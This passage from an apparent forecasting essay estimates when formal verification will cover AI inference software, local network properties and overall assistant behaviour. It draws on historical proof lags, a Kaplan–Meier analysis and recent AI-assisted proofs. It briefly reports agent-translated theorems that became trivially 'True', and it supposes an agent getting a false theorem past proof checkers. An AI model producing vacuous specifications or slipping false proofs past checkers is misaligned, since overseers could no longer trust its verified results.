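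*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) applies the same argument to statements that an AI's action both follows a policy and has no short description. Again, the part a checker can't prove is that the action has no short description. If the policy is a speed limit of 50 km/h, the record of an action might contain a million random sensor readings and a chosen speed of 30 km/h. The record is complex, but checking it against the policy takes one comparison. The theorem therefore doesn't imply Hasan's broader conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all complex actions that follow a policy.

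Each of these four theorems starts from an exact rule, so none is about missing specifications. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) treats the difficulty of choosing a target as a separate problem. It also acknowledges that worst-case results don't imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify.

### Which behaviour has a specification?

| Behaviour | Possible specification | Prospects |
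|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft from measured distances and speeds | A rule about those numbers | Exists |
| Keeping a machine within physical limits | A condition that a monitor enforces | Exists where sensors can measure the relevant quantities |
| Using files, money or laboratory equipment | A list of allowed actions, or approval before each one | Exists for simple rules |
| Noticing pedestrians | A detection distance, plus a model of what the camera records | Might get one for limited conditions |
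| Balancing an electricity grid | A limit on the probability of named failures | Might get one, but only as good as the world model |
| Giving good advice or doing no harm | None known | May never get a complete one |

A behaviour is easiest to specify when a machine can measure or record the relevant facts. Pérez-Acle recommends writing rules that can be checked against a visible event, such as the publication of a signed statement before an action. Developers can often replace a vague aim that has no specification, such as "never misuse the customer's money", with a narrower rule that has one, such as "never transfer more than £100 without the customer's signed approval". An agent that provably obeys the narrower rule could still waste the money through transfers of £100 or less.

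## When might comparable guarantees for machine learning components arrive?

The simplest forecast starts from the year machine learning got a stable abstraction and adds the time earlier fields typically took to get from a stable abstraction to a first proof. The obvious candidate for the starting year is 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer design.

Five of the lags give a rough cross-section of the four fields: 10 years for floating-point arithmetic, 11 for Curve25519, 14 for L4 microkernels, 14 for SHA-256 and 19 for C. A geometric mean suits them better than an ordinary average because one very long lag distorts it less. It is the fifth root of their product:

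(10 × 11 × 14 × 14 × 19)^(1/5) = 409,640^(1/5) ≈ 13.3 years

Adding the mean interval to 2017 gives 2030. Disputed dates barely change this estimate. For example, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* places CompCert in 2005 instead of 2008, which lowers the mean only to 12.8 years.

The 2030 forecast is about the software around a model. The 2017 paper defined a formula for turning weights and an input into an output, so a later proof could show that a program computes this formula. The paper did not define what a trained model should do, and nobody has published such a definition since. Without one, there is no starting date from which to forecast guarantees about a chatbot's overall behaviour.

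### Adding the systems that nobody has verified

The forecast is too optimistic because its five lags all come from systems that have been verified. By the end of 2026, Linux had gone without a full proof for 35 years, SQL for 40 years after its first standard, and the web standard HTML5 for 12 years after its publication in 2014. Their lags are unknown, but each must be longer than the wait so far. Statisticians call such cases right-censored.

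The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival times, can include these cases. At each lag where a proof appeared, the method calculates the fraction of still-waiting systems that stayed unverified. Multiplying the fractions up to a given lag gives the estimated share of systems still unverified after that many years. A censored case counts as a waiting system until its record ends and is left out of later fractions.

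| Years | Systems still waiting | What happened | Share still unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | Floating-point proof | 7/8 = 87.5% |
| 11 | 7 | Curve25519 proof | 87.5% × 6/7 = 75% |
| 12 | 6 | HTML5's record ends | 75% |
| 14 | 5 | L4 and SHA-256 proofs | 75% × 3/5 = 45% |
| 19 | 3 | C compiler proof | 45% × 2/3 = 30% |
| 35 | 2 | Linux's record ends | 30% |
| 40 | 1 | SQL's record ends | 30% |

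The median lag is 14 years, when the share of systems still unverified first falls to half or less. Counting from 2017, that gives 2031. The three unverified systems barely change the typical wait, but they keep the end of the curve at 30% from year 19 onward. On these figures, a new abstraction has a slightly better than even chance of a proof within 14 years and a 30% chance of still having none after 40.

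### Why eight hand-picked cases carry little weight

The 30% share that stays unverified depends heavily on choices that could easily have been different. For example, if the count for browsers starts with HTML 2.0 in 1995, the share rises to 37.5%.

If the curve includes all ten interfaces from the comparison table and the three unverified ones, its end depends on whether xv6, a teaching kernel, counts as a realistic Unix kernel. If it does, the unverified share falls to zero at 55 years, because Unix is the only interface with a record that long. If it doesn't, 26% stay unverified.

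Even if these eight systems were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval around the 30% would run from about 4% to 63%. But five are included because a proof exists and three because they are famous for lacking one. They also aren't independent, because most of the proofs weren't possible until the same tools existed.

The method also assumes that HTML5 has the same prospects after year 12 as systems that were still unverified at that age. Few people would expect that to be true, because a browser is much harder to specify than a hash function.

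### How much of the lag was proof work?

To see how much AI could shorten the wait, it helps to split each of the five lags into three parts:

lag = wait before the project + time for the specification + time for the proof

Project dates are available for four of the five. The K5 and Curve25519 figures are approximate.

| Interface | Lag in years | Before the project | The project itself |
|---|---|---|---|
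| C (CompCert) | 19 | 14 | 5 |
| L4 (seL4) | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Curve25519 (HACL*) | 11 | about 10 | about 1 |
| Floating-point arithmetic (AMD K5) | 10 | about 9 | about 1 |
| Average | 13.5 | 10.5 | 3 |

Proof was most of the work in these projects. It accounted for nearly 90% of the effort on seL4 and 76% of CompCert's lines. If proof took 85% of the time on an average project, it took about 2.5 years and left half a year for the specification and the program.

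Suppose AI agents make the proof 20 times faster, roughly what the comparisons from 2026 suggest. The average lag becomes:

10.5 + 0.5 + 2.5/20 ≈ 11.1 years

That moves the forecast only from 2030 to 2028, because most of the lag passed before anyone started. But if people were waiting mainly for proofs to become affordable, AI also removes most of the 10.5 years, and a proof could follow about seven months after a team starts work.

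Past software gives mixed evidence on whether better tools are enough to get a system verified. Curve25519 went unverified for ten years, and verifying it then took less than one person-year, which suggests that it had needed better tools. But the main SQL databases are still unverified after at least a decade of adequate tools, so making proofs easier may not be enough on its own.

### What happens when the specification already exists

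Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme case, because its statement has been settled since about 1637. Mathematicians began a multi-year effort to formalise the proof in Lean in 2024. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude then formalised it in 11 days, working largely on its own and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

The nearest equivalent for software is a translation of CompCert from Rocq into Lean. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one expert directing many agents finished it in about six weeks. The first version of CompCert took three person-years spread over five years, and the current version is several times larger. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages to the agents gave technical direction, and most of the rest were about organising the work.

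This is a best case, because the agents had the original definitions, theorems and proofs to follow. Even so, when the team had agents translate the definitions and theorem statements before any large-scale proof work, the first review found 1,091 theorems whose statements had become "True". Lean had accepted the files, and any of those theorems would have been trivial to prove.

The team caught the mistake by comparing the translation with the Rocq original. They later ran both compilers on more than 18,000 programs, and the intermediate code from the two compilers matched for every program. A team writing the first specification of an inference server would have no original to compare it with.

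### Can AI shorten the specification too?

*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* describes working out what old software was meant to do as an enormous problem. Much of that information is in old emails and bug reports that an agent will never see, and even the people who run the software may not know everything it does.

Adam Chlipala, a verification researcher, replied that this won't matter much in the long run. In Chlipala's example, AI could redesign a whole nuclear power station around a simpler specification based on its goal of producing electricity safely, instead of reconstructing what the old control software was supposed to do. Another reply was that specifications are easy if one picks the right boundary. For example, "no program in the sandbox can write to any file outside of it" is short and clear, even if nobody knows how to specify all of Linux.

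The sandbox argument applies well to AI agents, since their permissions can be specified in the same way. Chlipala's argument applies to the software around a model, much of which companies rewrite every few years anyway. It doesn't help with the model's overall behaviour. Redesigning a system lets engineers replace its awkward internal specifications with one about its purpose, but nobody can specify the purpose of a chatbot.

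Proofs also depend on definitions of languages and processors, and Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026) write in *Escaping the Quicksand* that each existing definition took a substantial group of researchers many years. They think a big step forward would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which is more than a typical research programme but a tiny fraction of spending on AI.

Progress since that July draft suggests that AI can speed up this work too. The security company Zellic started its x86 project in mid-September 2026 and published a proof about a complete program run at the end of October. Leip lists many restrictions, including that the model covers only single-threaded programs and that the theorem assumes one specific processor. In six weeks, Zellic built a useful model of part of x86, but it is still far from a definition that everyone could share.

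### Irving's forecast for the end of 2027

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving forecast that by the end of 2027 there would be proofs for the compilers Clang and GCC, a proof that Linux is memory-safe, and a proof of one whole chip. None of these existed in early December 2026, about a third of the way through the forecast period.

The closest progress for Clang is on LLVM, which does most of Clang's optimising. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, tested a tool called Trivet on 74 correct optimisations and 74 wrong ones. For each optimisation, a language model tries to prove it correct while also looking for an input that breaks it, and Lean checks whichever answer comes first. Trivet proved all the correct optimisations and refuted all but one of the wrong ones. Some of its proofs hold for numbers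 of any bit width and for loops of any length, which Alive2 can't handle.

These proofs each cover a single optimisation, and most of the 148 contained no loops. A proof of Clang would also have to cover the C++ code that decides when to apply each optimisation, and everything the compiler does before and after that step.

GCC has a more basic problem. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod point out that one part of GCC assumes it matters which object a pointer came from, while a later part treats pointers as plain integers. Those assumptions allow different optimisations and can't both be right. GCC's developers would probably have to change one of them before anyone could prove the compiler correct.

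Linux is not memory-safe today, so part of the work would be fixing it. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, from November 2026, describes a single run that found 948 Linux flaws that let an ordinary user take over the machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw, and also produced patches. Many such flaws are usually memory errors, though not all.

The amount of proof needed may no longer make verifying Linux impractical. In one reported case, Anthropic's no-crash proofs needed about 33 lines per machine instruction, and the xv6 proof needed about 180. If a small build of Linux has five million instructions, verifying it at those rates would take between 170 and 920 million lines of proof. Claude's no-crash proofs already total about 180 million lines.

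However, this calculation assumes that proofs grow in proportion to code, which may not hold for Linux because its parts share a great deal of data. Proofs about existing C code have so far been much smaller. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) covers parts of one compression library, using specifications that people approved. Galois' *High Voltage* describes a RAND-funded project to verify the WireGuard handshake in Linux, which is about 1,200 lines, or 0.003% of the kernel.

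A complete chip looks like the most achievable target, because agents had already written most of a proof about a multicore processor design by late 2026 and the forecast doesn't require a large chip. The author estimates the chance of a proof by the end of 2027 at about 60% for some complete manufactured chip, 15% each for Clang and a cut-down version of Linux, and 5% for GCC.

Irving added a caveat about AI-written specifications, and the 1,091 empty theorems in the CompCert translation show why it matters. If someone claimed to have "verified Clang", reviewers would need to examine the theorem closely before counting the claim as a success for the forecast.

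### Two other published forecasts

In December 2025 Kleppmann expected proof writing to become fully automatic "in the next few years". A year later, it nearly is for work that closely follows an existing proof, such as the CompCert translation, but not yet for new systems such as xv6, where the agents needed human help to get past bad abstractions.

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* was more cautious. It considered a speed-up of 3 to 10 times most plausible over the next few years, without a major effort to accelerate the field. It then asked how large a program people could verify with 7,500 person-years, the estimated cost of developing Linux by 2008. Using its quadratic formula and a tenfold speed-up:

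20 × (n / 10,000)² / 10 = 7,500, so n ≈ 610,000 lines

The essay rounds this to the order of 500,000 lines and advises most projects to stay well below that.

The estimated speed-up already looks too low, given the roughly twentyfold savings in 2026. The limit on size has held so far, as no known project has verified an existing program of 500,000 lines. The essay suggests zlib, SQLite, libcurl and two programs for running virtual machines as targets. Of these, there has been clear progress only on zlib, through Claude's proof about the Linux kernel's version.

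### Forecasts for machine learning

The ranges below are the author's judgements as of December 2026. They assume that AI keeps getting better at writing proofs and that no law or treaty stops its development. Each range has about an 80% chance of containing the date of the event, if the event happens at all. "Never" includes cases where people stop using this kind of system before anyone verifies it.

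| Guarantee | Condition | Range | Chance of never |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proof that a realistic inference stack computes a network's formula | The team can fix the design and trusts the chip | 2027–2030 | 5% |
| Production use of such a stack | Customers accept some loss of speed or flexibility | 2028–2033 | 10% |
| Routine verification of the main inference stacks | Chip makers publish usable definitions of their instructions | 2030–2040 | 30% |
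| Machine-checked proof, including rounding, for a small network in a certified product | A regulator gives credit for it | 2027–2031 | 10% |
| Proof that no combination of listed synonyms in a paragraph changes a leading language model's yes-or-no answer | Developers train the model to have this property | 2029–2042 | 45% |
| Proof that a narrow physical system keeps a named risk below a limit | People can test the world model | 2028–2036 | 15% |
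| Proof that a general assistant gives good advice or does no harm | Someone finds a definition that people accept | No useful range | 90% |

### Why the surrounding software comes first

The range for a first proof of an inference stack starts in 2027, well before the naive forecast, because engineers can write a specification for the stack and a team like Keystone's can design it to suit the proof.

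Joining the proofs for different layers may take longer than verifying each layer. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* reports that there are dozens of incompatible definitions of C and that proofs from different tools rarely work together. A verified tensor compiler is of limited use if its definition of a matrix product differs from the one in the GPU kernel's proof.

Production use could follow quickly where verified code fits into existing software. WireGuard began adopting verified versions of Curve25519 in January 2018, months after HACL*'s developers published their proof. WireGuard's *Formally Verified Cryptographic Primitive Implementations* reports that the new 64-bit code took about 10% fewer processor cycles than the old code on one laptop. Companies replace GPU kernels just as readily when the new ones are faster. They will be less willing to adopt a new server,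 or to accept a fixed order of operations that slows everything down.

AI software changes often, which used to make routine verification look much harder. The translation of CompCert into Lean gives some reason for optimism. Wang and colleagues had an AI model spend 24 hours improving the Lean version of the compiler, on the condition that the correctness theorem stayed proved. On a set of small tests, programs compiled by the improved version ran in 11.7% less time than those compiled by the original CompCert. The same experiment with the Rocq version saved 2.3%, but each version was tried only once, so chance may explain part of the difference. If agents can keep a proof intact while rewriting a compiler, frequent updates are less of an obstacle to verification.

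Some developers will choose to check each output instead of proving the whole compiler correct. *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026) measured both approaches with AI agents and found that full verification can take substantially more work. But checking adds work to every compilation, because the compiler must produce evidence for each program. This extra work is easier to accept for a GPU kernel that is compiled once and runs billions of times.

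The 30% chance that verification never becomes routine mainly reflects the worry that chip makers will keep their machine instructions secret and go on changing their number formats. It matches the Kaplan–Meier result by coincidence.

### Why local properties could stall

Making proofs easier to write helps less with trained networks than with software, because network verifiers already generate their proofs automatically. They fail when there are too many cases to check or their bounds are too loose. AI may find better methods, and it has already built a competitive verifier, but the historical lags don't show how long a mathematical advance takes.

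The property may also be false. If some odd combination of synonyms changes the model's answer, no progress in verification will produce a proof. Developers would have to train the model until the property held, and networks trained to be verifiable have so far been noticeably less accurate. A company might reasonably prefer the more accurate model. The forecast for a large language model therefore depends partly on what customers will pay for, which accounts for much of the 45%.

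Tools can already verify the small ACAS Xu networks in minutes, but they still need to handle rounding correctly and produce proofs that a separate checker accepts. Both are ordinary engineering problems of the kind that AI agents have recently become good at solving.

### Why overall behaviour may never get a proof

For a narrow physical system, people can measure what matters and test the world model against reality. The range starts in 2028 because the first examples will probably be simple, such as a warehouse vehicle that must not hit a shelf. Systems that depend on predicting human behaviour would come near the end of the range, if at all.

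There is still no definition of good behaviour against which to verify a general assistant, and faster proofs don't supply one. The history of software verification gives no basis for estimating when such an assistant could be verified, because none of the verified systems had a purpose this vague.

The remaining 10% allows for the possibility that people accept a long list of narrow rules as a substitute definition of acceptable behaviour, much as they accept building codes without a theory of what makes a good building. Very capable AI might also help people agree on such a list. It is doubtful that the result would count as a proof of good behaviour, so a stricter reader could put the chance that such a proof never arrives closer to 100%.

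### Signs that would move the forecasts

| Forecast | Earlier if | Later if |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding software | Keystone's developers publish a proof that covers a real model, or a GPU maker publishes a machine-readable definition of its instructions, as Arm did in 2017 | The WireGuard project produces a list of obstacles instead of a proof, or new number formats keep arriving every two years |
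| Local properties | A verifier solves the vision transformer problems that defeated the 2026 winner, then does the same for models with millions of parameters | Proofs for transformers still fail at a few dozen tokens in 2028, or networks trained for verification stay far less accurate |
| Overall behaviour | Two teams independently write specifications for the same behaviour and prove them equivalent, or a world model correctly predicts events its builders had not seen | ARIA's programme ends in 2027 with results only for ordinary software, or a system that obeys its proved specification causes serious harm |

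One development that would affect all the forecasts is a way to scale the tools that turn code and specifications into statements to prove. Inside proof assistants, this step "has not scaled so far", according to slides that Lean (2026) published in June. A solution would make large programs, including inference servers, easier to verify.

The ranges in the table depend just as much on trust in the proof checkers. Leo de Moura, Lean's creator, said in an interview that Lean proofs can now go through two verified checkers, with a third coming soon (Lorica, 2026, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*). If an agent got a false theorem past all of them, people would have to re-examine many of the proofs from 2026, and every range would move later.
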